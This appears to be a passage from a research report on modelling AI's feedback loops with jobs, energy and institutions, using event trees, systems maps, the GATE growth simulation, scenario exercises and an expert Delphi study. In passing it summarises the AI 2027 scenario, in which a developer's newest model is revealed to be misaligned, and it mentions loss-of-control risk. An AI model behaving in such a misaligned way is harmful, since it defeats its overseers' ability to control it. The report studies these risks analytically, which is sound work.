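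This position is weakest on timing. If organisations change slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues say, regulators will be slow to reform too. Slow adoption by businesses gives the regulator more time, but some effects don't depend on how fast businesses adopt AI. Fewer than seven weeks passed between the PHP alert in October and the NSA outage. An agency can't redesign its computer systems that quickly, so it has to build in resilience before the next alert. Ageing systems make this harder, as Geller (2026) pointed out in *‘What the hell is going on?’*.

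Despite their difference in tone, Kapoor and colleagues and Kulveit and colleagues both want stronger institutions. Kulveit and colleagues call for faster and more representative democratic processes, and for laws and decisions that people can understand without AI. But they are much less confident than Kapoor and colleagues that stronger institutions will be enough, and they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

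### Measuring the capacity to govern

Finding out which feedback loop is stronger requires measuring how well institutions work, and counting their output can mislead. If a court uses AI to decide twice as many cases, its judges may be working better, or they may be signing drafts that they no longer read. The case count would be the same either way, and the difference would show only in an unusual case. Budgets and staff numbers can also mislead, because an agency with 200 inspectors may have none who can test a frontier model.

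Kulveit and colleagues suggest several political indicators, including the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in legal processes and policymaking, and how far democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. They leave open how to tell whether AI is helping people or displacing their influence. Complexity is especially ambiguous, since laws were growing longer before anyone used AI to write them.

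Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used another source of evidence, companies' annual reports. AISI's resilience team paid for the study, which covers 9,821 reports from 1,362 companies listed in Britain. Jaworski and Sutton searched the reports for AI-related terms and found 24,189 relevant passages. A language model then sorted these by whether the company described using AI, a risk from AI, an AI supplier or actual harm, and rated how specific each statement was. A statement about risk counted as substantive only if it described a particular mechanism and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

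| Share of annual reports | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Describe using AI | 13.8% | 45.2% |
| Mention any risk from AI | 2.8% | 41.2% |
| Mention risks to the workforce | 0.3% | 8.5% |
| Mention environmental risks from AI | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| Describe a risk from AI substantively | 0.3% | 4.3% |

Companies now mention AI risks far more often, but only about one in ten of the 2025 reports that mention them does so substantively. Jaworski and Sutton suggest that companies may not yet know how to manage these risks, that they may fear legal liability if they are specific, or that annual reports may encourage vague language. Each explanation would call for a different response from regulators, and the reports can't show which is right.

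The study also found reliance on a few suppliers. Microsoft appeared in 98 of the 2025 reports, Google in 47, Amazon in 42 and OpenAI in 38. Fewer than a fifth of the reports named or referred to any AI supplier, so the extent of this reliance is unclear. A regulator could be reluctant to restrict a supplier's product if many companies depend on it, because the restriction would disrupt all of them.

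Reports that don't mention AI risk are even harder to interpret. Of 20 reports from data-infrastructure companies, 18 mentioned no risk from AI, although over half described using it. Across all 9,821 reports, the model flagged only nine passages as describing harm that AI had caused. Jaworski and Sutton read the nine and confirmed five, which came from four reports. They conclude that annual reports are the wrong place to look for incidents, not that incidents are this rare.

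The method is fairly reliable for broad trends. Jaworski and Sutton compared the model's labels with a person's on 474 passages. The model identified 97% of the passages about risk, and 82% of its risk labels were correct, but only 57% of its labels for AI use were. One person produced the human labels and reviewed the disagreements, so the study didn't measure how often two people would have agreed.

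The study's largest limitation is that a company's statements don't show how well it manages AI. The study also covers listed companies, not public bodies, and even the 23 reports in its "government" category come from companies. Applying the method to the annual reports of courts and regulators would show when they began to mention AI, but not whether they could still work without it. To test that, an agency could give its officials a sample of old cases to decide without AI each year, and record how many they decide correctly and how long they take.

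## Causal models: event trees, systems maps and simulations

Most of the feedback loops described so far are short chains in which researchers have measured only one or two links. To find out how these loops act together, an assessor needs a causal model, which sets out what affects what and, where possible, by how much. The models that safety engineers normally use, such as event trees, can represent an attack on a hospital but not a feedback loop. Systems maps can represent loops and simulations can quantify them, but many of the numbers are still guesses.

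### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with an initiating event and works forward through what could happen next. Suppose criminals use a new AI model to attack hospitals ten times a year. They get into the network in 20% of attempts, staff fail to notice them in 30% of those cases, and the backup systems then fail half of the time. The expected number of shutdowns is:

10 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.3 a year

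A fault tree starts with the unwanted outcome and works backward to its causes. Causes that must all occur meet at an AND gate, and causes that are each sufficient meet at an OR gate. For example, a hospital shuts down if attackers get in AND staff miss them AND the backups fail. The attackers can get in through a software flaw OR with a stolen password. Better backups would help however the attackers got in, while fixing the software would help only if they used the flaw.

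According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, both methods were first used on a large scale in a 1975 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of reactor safety. Engineers can divide a power plant into parts with known failure rates, such as pumps and valves, but an AI model has no such parts, and its behaviour can change with each update.

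Jackson and colleagues describe how a team led by Malcolm Murray adapted this approach to AI. The team estimates how often an attack happens without AI, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. Experts use an AI model's test results to judge how much the model would raise each estimate. A computer then repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the experts' ranges, which gives a range for annual damage.

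An event tree can capture the help that the model gives attackers, but not the hospital's own response to AI. If the hospital responds to AI by cutting its network engineers, staff might miss 60% of break-ins the next year instead of 30%, which would double expected shutdowns to 0.6. The tree leaves out that change because every branch runs forward from the attack. The assessor can draw a new tree with the 60% figure, but has to get that figure from another source.

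### Bayesian networks and the ban on cycles

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. When new evidence arrives, such as a test result or an incident, the modeller can update the whole network.

Standard Bayesian networks can't contain cycles, and a small example shows why. Suppose heavy reliance on AI makes a shortage of experienced checkers 90% likely, and light reliance makes it 10% likely. Suppose also that a shortage makes heavy reliance 90% likely, and that without a shortage it is 10% likely. A Bayesian network calculates the probability of each combination by multiplying every variable's probability given its causes:

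| | Shortage | No shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy reliance | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Light reliance | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

The values in the four cells aren't probabilities, because the cells cover every possibility but the values add up to 1.64 instead of 1.

The modeller can get around this by unrolling the loop, which means giving each variable a separate copy for each period:

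reliance on AI in 2026 → (−) trainees hired in 2026 → (+) experienced checkers in 2036 → (−) reliance on AI in 2036

Every arrow now points forward in time, so there is no cycle, but the network needs a lot of information. If it has eight yes-or-no variables, each depending on two others and on its own value the year before, each variable needs 2³ = 8 probabilities, so the network needs 64. If the links change every year as AI improves, a ten-year model needs 640. Jackson and colleagues consider such models technically feasible but warn that they greatly increase the number of estimates and the uncertainty. They acknowledge that this limit applies to a Bayesian network some of them proposed for setting thresholds for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

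Most current models also assume that their parameters are independent. If an attack has three steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds 12.5% of the time when the steps are independent but 50% of the time when the same AI ability decides all three. Jackson and colleagues think such correlations are likely, since a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating the correlations takes a lot of work, because five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45.

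### What risk modellers still lack

Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what counts as the "state of the art" risk modelling that the EU's Code requires. They report that the people who write scenarios often work separately from those who estimate probabilities. As a result, the estimators tend to quantify whatever they have data on, and the scenarios lack the probabilities decision-makers need. Traditional methods also handle feedback poorly, for example when AI changes the balance between attackers and defenders.

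The paper covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and some forms of loss of control. A footnote excludes labour displacement but notes that some of the same questions may arise there. One of them is how to make models comparable. Cybersecurity teams share a catalogue of attackers' steps called MITRE ATT&CK, but CBRN weapons, manipulation and loss of control have no equivalent. Models of AI's effects on jobs would need something similar, since "junior hiring" can mean job advertisements in one study and people aged 22 to 25 on a payroll in another.

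Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in risk management into three types, depending on whether scientists disagree, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or organisations fail to do what everyone already accepts. The neglect of feedbacks is partly a problem of the last type. They include broader socio-economic and political factors in the context that assessors should establish at the start, so a developer that ignores effects on jobs can't blame a lack of science alone. However, they prioritise a safety standard for settings where the main aim is to protect human life and physical integrity, which makes a slow loss of auditors easier to overlook.

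Probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's method of combining such trees into overall estimates, can trace harms further into society. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, and the tools and surroundings that let it act. They then trace how these could harm individuals, society or the natural world, and also work backward from the harms. Assessors describe how a harm accumulates, changes or grows as it spreads. They place its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is too little data for exact figures.

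Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They criticise existing methods for missing the feedback between technical and social systems, but their own pathways end at the harm. An assessor could use the method to trace how AI reduces the number of auditors, which would count as "projected" on the four-step scale. To reach "fed back", the assessor would have to add a link from the loss of auditors to weaker oversight of AI.

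One of their techniques, "bottleneck analysis", could capture half of that loop. The assessor raises one factor to its highest plausible level and holds the others fixed. For example, the assessor could assume that society has become much worse at checking information, keep AI's abilities as they are, and look for harms that become possible. But in a feedback loop the other factors don't stay fixed, so the assessor would also have to work out how AI contributed to that decline.

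### Building a systems map

A systems map needs no probabilities, so it can include loops from the start. The example below is a map for exploring whether greater use of AI could weaken one country's ability to oversee AI over 20 years. The shortage of experienced staff might not show up over a shorter period.

The next choice is the boundary. A factor belongs inside the map if it affects the others and they affect it in return. The supply of imported chips stays outside because it influences computing capacity, but one country's junior hiring barely affects the world's chip factories. That leaves eight variables:

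- AI use
- computing capacity
- the wait for a grid connection
- junior hiring
- experienced staff
- income-tax revenue
- the AI regulator's capacity
- opposition to data centres

The mapper then draws the direct links and gives each a sign and a rough delay. The delays in the table are assumptions, and the evidence for the links varies considerably.

| Link | Sign | Delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
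| Computing capacity → AI use | + | Months | AI becomes cheaper and more available |
| AI use → computing capacity | + | 1–3 years | Revenue pays for data centres |
| Computing capacity → grid wait | + | Months | More data centres compete for connections |
| Grid wait → computing capacity | − | 2–5 years | Projects open late or not at all |
| AI use → junior hiring | − | 1–3 years | Firms automate trainees' tasks |
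| Junior hiring → experienced staff | + | About 10 years | Trainees gain experience |
| Experienced staff → AI use | − | 1–2 years | Firms short of staff turn to AI |
| Junior hiring → income-tax revenue | + | Under a year | More people pay tax on wages |
| Income-tax revenue → regulator's capacity | + | 1–2 years | The government can afford more inspectors |
| Experienced staff → regulator's capacity | + | 1–2 years | The regulator recruits from the same professions |
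| Regulator's capacity → AI use | − | 1–3 years | Inspectors keep some products off the market |
| Junior hiring → opposition to data centres | − | 1–2 years | Fewer voters blame AI for lost jobs |
| Opposition to data centres → computing capacity | − | 1–3 years | Councils refuse permits |

To find the loops, the mapper follows the arrows from each variable until they lead back to it, without passing through any other variable twice. An even number of minuses makes a loop reinforcing. This map has six loops:

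- **Investment:** AI use → computing capacity → AI use. No minuses, so it reinforces.
- **Grid:** computing capacity → grid wait → computing capacity. One minus, so it balances.
- **Training:** AI use → junior hiring → experienced staff → AI use. Two minuses, so it reinforces.
- **Budget:** AI use → junior hiring → income-tax revenue → regulator's capacity → AI use. Two minuses, so it reinforces.
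- **Recruitment:** AI use → junior hiring → experienced staff → regulator's capacity → AI use. Two minuses, so it reinforces.
- **Opposition:** AI use → junior hiring → opposition to data centres → computing capacity → AI use. Three minuses, so it balances.

One strong balancing loop can outweigh several weak reinforcing ones, so having four reinforcing loops and only two balancing ones doesn't mean that AI use will grow uncontrollably. The delays give a better idea of the order of events. The investment and grid loops can take effect within a few years, whereas the training and recruitment loops take more than ten.

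Reversing the sign of one uncertain link can turn reinforcing loops into balancing ones. If regulation increases AI use by building trust, for example, the budget and recruitment loops become balancing. A careful mapper would draw both versions of the map.

The choice of boundary can matter even more. Suppose a panel on jobs and institutions leaves computing capacity, the grid and opposition to data centres off its map. Only the training, budget and recruitment loops remain, and all three are reinforcing. The panel would find nothing to slow them, but only because it left out the balancing loops. Jedlička made a similar objection to the argument about gradual disempowerment.

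### Mapping with the people involved

Someone who draws a map alone will miss links that are obvious to people who work in the system. In participatory mapping, the people involved build or correct the map together. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies this to algorithms used by public bodies, basing its maps on algorithm registers, which are public lists of these algorithms. Participants use a worksheet to place themselves on the map, say which parts they are connected to, and identify missing components and connections. They also record their assumptions and anything this kind of map can't represent well.

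One question is about participants' experience of complaints procedures. This is useful because a register may describe how complaints are supposed to be handled, while an official who handles them knows where they get stuck. An accountant working on the map of jobs, energy and institutions might point out that trainees now learn by checking AI's work, which would weaken the training loop. A grid planner might add that the waiting list includes projects nobody will build. But a group can agree on a link merely because it sounds plausible, so each link still needs evidence.

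Other work on AI uses maps in similar ways. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses them to teach students how feedback can amplify bias, using the example of AI in real estate. If an AI tool recommends a district to buyers, their purchases can push up prices there, and the higher prices become data for the next version of the tool. Over time this could affect urban planning and social mobility. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) proposes a system for governing AI that includes such maps as one layer. Designers would use the maps to choose safeguards and decide how strict those safeguards should be.

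*Decoding the Black Box* (2025) gives audits as an example of a balancing loop in AI governance. Auditors find a bias, someone corrects it, and the system drifts less. Audits need experienced auditors, so if the training loop in the eight-variable map reduces their number, it also weakens this balancing loop.

Kilian's framework for structural risk comes closest to a general map of AI and society. It traces three underlying drivers, trust, power and incentives, from individuals and companies up to states and the whole world. An example diagram contains two reinforcing loops, one about the information people rely on and the other about imbalances of power. In the first, disinformation reduces trust, and governments may respond with their own AI-generated messages, which reduce it further.

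Kilian also proposes, but has not yet built, an index of how far AI has spread, how deeply companies and armed forces have integrated it, how well policy is keeping up, and how much people and organisations depend on it. Analysts would convert each measure to a common scale, such as 1 to 100. Kilian says the index would measure underlying forces rather than any specific risk. It could give early warning of trouble, but analysts couldn't tell from a score how strong a feedback loop is. If dependence on AI rises from 40 to 60 while the number of trainees falls, one may have caused the other, or remote work may have reduced the number of trainees.

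### How strong is a loop?

To estimate a loop's effect, an assessor needs to know how much of a change returns after each trip around it. Suppose cheaper AI leads accounting firms to hand another 2% of their checking to AI. This is the direct effect, *d*. The training loop then leads them to hand over more, and so on. If each round is *g* times as large as the one before, the total is:

total = *d* + *dg* + *dg*² + … = *d* ÷ (1 − *g*)

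The formula works when *g* is between −1 and 1. A balancing loop has a negative *g*, so the total effect is smaller than the direct effect.

| Return per round (*g*) | Total effect when *d* = 2 |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 20 |

If *g* is 1 or more, the rounds never shrink, and the total effect grows until something else stops it, such as firms having no checking left to hand over.

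When *g* is high, a small error in it can change the total greatly. For example, raising *g* from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total. Even smaller errors in the individual links can have the same effect, because *g* is the product of the strengths of all the links in the loop. If each of the training loop's three links passes on 93% of a change, *g* is 0.93³ ≈ 0.80 and the total is about 10. If each passes on 96.5%, *g* is about 0.90 and the total is about 20. Labour economists still disagree about whether AI caused most of the fall in junior hiring, so nobody can measure these links to within 4%.

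Leaving out a loop can be just as serious. When several loops pass through the same variable, their returns add up. If the training loop returns 0.5, the budget loop 0.3 and the opposition loop −0.4, together they return 0.4, and a direct effect of 2 grows to 3.3. An assessor who leaves out the opposition loop gets a combined return of 0.8 and a total effect of 10, three times as large.

### What delays add

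The formula gives the total after every round has finished, which can take a very long time. If one round of the training loop takes ten years, the effect builds up as follows:

| Time | Total at *g* = 0.5 | Total at *g* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| After 10 years | 3 | 3.8 |
| After 20 years | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| After 30 years | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Eventually | 4 | 20 |

A researcher measuring the effect before the first round ends would find 2 in both cases. In reality, some of the return would arrive earlier because trainees become experts at different times, but it would be small and hard to detect. An assessor therefore can't conclude from the first few years of data that a slow loop is weak. The final row is mostly theoretical, because AI and the links will change long before the loop is complete.

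Delays can also make a balancing loop overshoot. Suppose a regional grid can supply 10 GW and data centres use 4 GW. Companies order data centres to use the remaining 6 GW, but construction takes three years. If they look only at current use, they will see 6 GW still free in each of the next two years and order as much again each time. When everything opens, demand will be 4 + 3 × 6 = 22 GW, more than twice what the grid can supply. Scarce power, which had seemed not to matter, would then abruptly stop construction.

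System dynamics is the usual method for simulating such delays. It represents slow-changing quantities as stocks, which rise with inflows and fall with outflows. For example, the number of experienced auditors is a stock, with newly qualified trainees as the inflow and retirements as the outflow. *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025) shows how software can turn a stock-and-flow model into a loop diagram automatically, using an epidemic model as an example. The conversion combines inflows, outflows and other influences into one kind of link. Going from a diagram to a simulation is harder, because the modeller has to restore those distinctions and supply equations and numbers.

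### GATE, a simulation of the investment loop

The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, simulates a full loop between AI and the economy. Epoch AI built it and described it in *GATE* (2025). Users can change its assumptions in an interactive version. The loop is:

investment → (+) computing → (+) tasks AI can do → (+) economic output → (+) investment

The model measures computing as "effective compute" (*C*), which is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. Better software improves all existing hardware, while better chips help only when someone buys them:

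change in *C* = gains from better software − worn-out or obsolete hardware + new hardware

About 30% of the hardware goes out of use each year. The cost of expansion rises more than in proportion to the speed of construction.

Automation begins at one level of computing and is complete at a much higher level. In between, each tenfold increase in computing automates the same additional share of tasks. If the two levels are five tenfold increases apart, each increase automates another fifth of the tasks that AI couldn't do at the start. In this step, computing mainly means the amount developers use to train the largest model, although running a model for longer can partly make up for less training.

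The remaining computing runs "digital workers", which do the automated tasks. Output then depends on the combined labour of people and AI (*L*), ordinary capital such as factories (*K*), and resources in fixed supply such as land (*F*):

output = *A* × *L*^(1−α−μ) × *K*^α × *F*^μ

The exponents set how much each input matters, and *A* is the general level of technology, which GATE holds constant. As in Korinek and Suh's model, the tasks that AI can't do limit the gains from automating the rest. At the default setting, unlimited digital workers on half of all tasks would raise *L* only about 2.9-fold if people stayed in their old jobs, and about 5.8-fold if everyone moved to the other half of the tasks.

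An imaginary planner divides output among consumption, chips, research and other capital to give a typical household the best possible consumption over time. The planner foresees the gains from automation, so it invests heavily long before they arrive.

### What GATE projects

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the model's default settings, annual growth can pass 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI that can do about 50% to 70% of tasks. Both worked on the model and were surprised by how easily growth accelerated.

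They then added three restrictions: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever automate, and workers can't change tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, which is comparable to the fastest years of East Asia's twentieth-century booms.

Some results are unrealistic. The default settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Restricting developers' returns and adding uncertainty for investors lowers initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual investment.

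Potlogea and Ho take this gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they accept that the model may be missing something investors can see. The second explanation deserves more weight, because the default model doesn't explicitly include the waits for grid connections, worries about regulation and uncertain demand that real investors face.

Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) also reports that the world could build enough computing to automate most tasks within two decades, even under conservative assumptions about research. This result depends on the assumption that enough computing and innovation can eventually automate any task. The model can therefore be used to estimate how soon full automation might arrive if it is possible, but not to test whether it is possible.

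### What GATE leaves out

Comparing GATE with the eight-variable map shows which feedbacks it can capture.

| Part of the map | Treatment in GATE |
|---|---|
| Investment loop | Modelled in detail |
| Wait for a grid connection | No electricity supply, only higher costs for fast expansion |
| Junior hiring and experience | No difference between trainees and experts |
| Income-tax revenue | No government budget |
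| Regulator's capacity | Users can add a cap on training runs or a tax on hardware |
| Opposition to data centres | Not included |

GATE has a physical limit on computing, but it is too high to matter soon. The limit is based on the heat that computers give off and allows for 1% of the solar energy the Earth receives, which works out at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 3 × 10²² operations a year, so the world's AI computing in January 2026, equal to about 15 million H100s, could do roughly 4.5 × 10²⁹ a year. The limit is more than 400 million times higher. A local grid could stop a data centre this year, even though the world's computing is far below the limit. Epoch AI's paper lists electricity supply as a priority for future work.

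Because the model has a single planner, it leaves out prices, wages and competition between developers. It therefore can't show how a race between companies might shorten safety tests, or how lower wages might slow automation. Like Korinek and Suh's basic model, it has only one household, so lost wages can't weaken demand.

Other omissions work in the opposite direction. GATE leaves out progress in other technologies, which would make growth faster. Some AI researchers also think it is too conservative because it doesn't allow AI to improve its own software very rapidly without more hardware. Potlogea and Ho argue that criticism from both sides should make people less confident in either extreme. But the errors may not cancel out, and someone would have to estimate both to find out.

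On the four-step scale, GATE reaches "fed back" for AI's effect on the economy, because higher output changes how much AI the economy builds. It doesn't reach that step for AI governance. A developer could use GATE to explore how quickly computing might grow, but not whether governments could still inspect the resulting models.

Agent-based models can replace the single planner. Each person, company or government follows its own rules, and the modeller runs the simulation hundreds or thousands of times to see which patterns emerge. For example, accounting firms could adopt AI when their rivals do, while a regulator with a fixed number of inspectors chooses which firms to visit. Kilian recommends this approach for structural risks but has not run such a simulation. The proposed index would supply the starting values. Kilian also warns that too many agents and too much complexity make a model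 useless.

### Testing the models

The best test of a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is impossible for catastrophes that have never occurred. Slow social effects can be tested this way, because employers hire trainees and grids connect data centres every year. A model of the map could predict next year's junior hiring, and the prediction could be checked within months. The return links are harder to test, since the effect of today's hiring on the oversight of AI won't be fully visible until the late 2030s.

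Modellers can also test one link at a time. Jackson and colleagues suggest using experiments, such as measuring how much an AI model helps novice hackers. For the training loop, a reliance drill could compare how many planted errors new and experienced auditors find, so modellers wouldn't have to wait ten years for a shortage.

Another check is to change each input and see how much the result changes. If doubling the grid delay barely changes the result, a rough estimate of the delay is enough. For GATE, Epoch AI recommends changing the settings slightly whenever a result looks odd, because the software sometimes fails to find the planner's best choice. It also warns that GATE's numbers are much less reliable than its general patterns and are not Epoch AI's forecasts. The *Epoch impact report 2025* lists matching the model to real data as work still to be finished.

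Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily help. Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop were sceptical of complex models built on sparse data, because they can give a false sense of accuracy. An assessor who knows only that *g* lies between 0.5 and 0.9 should report that the total is between 4 and 20. Reporting only 6.7, calculated from the midpoint of *g*, would hide most of this uncertainty.

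How much precision an assessor needs depends on the decision. A causal model that includes only some of the ways AI could cause harm gives a lower bound on the risk, which may be enough to decide what to fix first but not to show that an AI model is safe to release. Similarly, an estimate of 4 to 20 can justify paying firms to keep training auditors if the policy would be worthwhile even at 4.

Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models built on different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the damage but rank the possible remedies in the same order, which can be enough for a decision. But agreement is much weaker evidence if the models all leave out the same factor. Five growth models without an electricity grid could all project 20% growth and be wrong for the same reason. Adding one model that includes the grid would test that projection better than adding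 five more that omit it.

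## Scenario analysis and expert forecasts

Assessors can't simulate many of the links between AI, jobs, energy and government because nobody has the necessary equations and numbers. They can instead write scenarios, which are internally consistent accounts of different futures. They can also use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting and combining experts' judgements. Governments and researchers did both on a large scale in 2025 and 2026. Jobs are a main driver of events in one of three well-known scenario exercises, but energy isn't in any of them. In surveys, experts have estimated the probability of catastrophic harm from unemployment and environmental damage, but they weren't asked how that harm would change AI.

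### Building a set of scenarios

The British government's scenarios for 2030 followed the usual steps of scenario analysis. In the first round, in 2023, officials and more than 70 experts chose five important and highly uncertain drivers: AI's capabilities, access to AI, its safety, its adoption and geopolitics. They defined two extreme outcomes for each driver, which gave 32 combinations. They then compared each outcome with every other and removed the implausible combinations, leaving 13. The experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a narrative for each. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the scenarios using much the same method.

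Planners can then derive warning signs that show which future is approaching. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend observable triggers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the think tank RAND. If AI finishes software projects of several weeks unaided, for example, planners should reconsider any scenario in which progress is slow. For jobs, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues suggest that policy can respond to observed effects such as displacement. Waiting for effects to appear works for retraining people who have just lost their jobs, but is riskier for the supply of auditors, because a shortage takes about ten years to appear.

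Removing combinations is the step that most needs checking, because a group can easily reject a future that seems odd without saying which link makes it impossible. In cross-impact balance, a method from energy and climate research, the group must record its reasons as scores.

### A cross-impact balance with three drivers

A scenario analysis might use three drivers with two states each. AI capability growth is fast or slow, the power supply is ample or tight, and the institutional response is strong or weak. A strong response means the government tests models carefully and builds power lines quickly.

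The group scores how much each state helps or hinders the states of the other drivers, from −3 to +3. In the table, the opposite state always gets the opposite score. For example, tight power gives fast growth −2, so it gives slow growth +2. (All the scores are invented.)

| Source | Fast growth | Ample power | Strong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | | −2 | +1 |
| Slow growth | | +1 | −1 |
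| Ample power | +2 | | +1 |
| Tight power | −2 | | −2 |
| Strong response | −1 | +3 | |
| Weak response | +1 | −2 | |

Fast AI growth uses up the available electricity, but it also alarms governments into acting. When electricity is scarce, AI development slows, and high bills and shortages keep officials busy. A strong government response delays some AI models but expands the grid.

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, give the formula for adding up the scores:

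θ(*j*, *l*) = sum of *C*(*i* → *j*) over all other drivers *i*

Here θ is the total support for state *l* of driver *j*, and *C* is the score that driver *i*'s current state contributes to that total. A combination is consistent if no driver has another state with more support than its current one.

The combination of fast growth, tight power and a weak response fails because slow growth scores higher than fast growth. Tight power gives fast growth −2 and the weak response gives it +1, for a total of −1, while slow growth gets +1. The next table shows the totals for all eight combinations. A positive total supports the state named at the top of the column, and a negative total supports its opposite.

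| Combination | Fast growth | Ample power | Strong response | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, ample, strong | +1 | +1 | +2 | Yes |
| Fast, ample, weak | +3 | −4 | +2 | No |
| Fast, tight, strong | −3 | +1 | −1 | No |
| Fast, tight, weak | −1 | −4 | −1 | No |
| Slow, ample, strong | +1 | +4 | 0 | No |
| Slow, ample, weak | +3 | −1 | 0 | No |
| Slow, tight, strong | −3 | +4 | −3 | No |
| Slow, tight, weak | −1 | −1 | −3 | Yes |

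Two scenarios remain. In one, the government expands the power grid and AI grows quickly under supervision. In the other, weak government and scarce electricity limit AI's growth.

But if developers generate their own electricity, as xAI did with gas turbines, tight power might have no effect on growth, and its score would change from −2 to 0. That one change makes the scenario of slow AI growth, tight power and weak oversight inconsistent. The scenario that replaces it has fast AI growth with the same tight power and weak oversight, which is far more dangerous.

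The method also has trouble with balancing loops. If the group drops the institutional response and keeps only growth and power, no combination is consistent. Fast growth makes power tight, tight power slows growth, slow growth frees up power, and ample power speeds growth up again. Ross and Ross explain that repeated updating can end in such a cycle instead of a fixed scenario. An analyst who keeps only the consistent combinations would discard the cycle, even though data-centre construction could plausibly follow it.

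### Three scenario exercises compared

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the OECD, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress slows, AI can do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. If it continues, AI can do many professional tasks that take people a month. Hobbs and colleagues also rate nine abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, on a scale of 1 to 5. The scenarios contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

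These scenarios describe what AI can do but not how it affects society. Hobbs and colleagues consider how limited inputs could restrict the largest training runs, so a shortage can slow AI in their scenarios. But AI doesn't cause the shortage, and neither unemployment nor government action changes AI's course. This is reasonable for a paper about capabilities, but an assessor who uses the scenarios as a baseline has to add every feedback separately.

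The British scenarios cover much more. For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science separated job losses from adoption and made them a sixth driver, because AI can be widely used without displacing many people. This helps distinguish two of the scenarios, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy". In both, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. The labour market adapts in the first, while in the second AI displaces workers widely and most of the profits go abroad.

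Energy is not one of the scenarios' six drivers. The capability driver covers whether computing, data or algorithms will limit progress, so electricity could enter only through computing. International cooperation is a driver, but the scenarios deliberately leave out any action by the British government so that departments can test their own policies against them. This makes sense for testing policy, but it leaves officials to consider for themselves whether job losses would lead Parliament to restrict AI.

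AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells a single story month by month and then splits it into two endings. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and this reinforcing loop drives the plot. People lose jobs and protest, but the turning point comes when someone leaks evidence that the company's newest model is misaligned. A committee of company and government officials then decides whether to slow down, and each choice leads to a different ending. The scenario treats power consumption mostly as background.

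| Exercise | Jobs | Energy | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Outside the scenarios | At most a limit on inputs | Outside the scenarios |
| British government | A driver | Not a separate driver | International cooperation is a driver; British policy is left out |
| AI 2027 | Mostly a consequence | Mostly background | A driver at the turning point |

AI 2027 shows feedback most clearly of the three because it follows causes and effects through time. The OECD and British scenarios cover a wider range of outcomes. A useful next exercise would combine these approaches by writing a month-by-month story for each British scenario, including the government's reaction.

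### The Delphi study of 24 risks

None of these exercises gives a probability for each of its scenarios. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led from MIT, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries for probabilities of harm. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

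The experts rated 24 risks in total. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated any given risk. They rated a risk by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they take "pragmatic", cost-effective ones.

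Without new measures, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures, five stayed above 10%:

- dangerous AI capabilities: 12%, down from 21.5%
- weapons and cyberattacks: 12%, down from 21%
- environmental harm: 12%
- inequality and unemployment: 11%
- concentration of power: 11%, down from 18%

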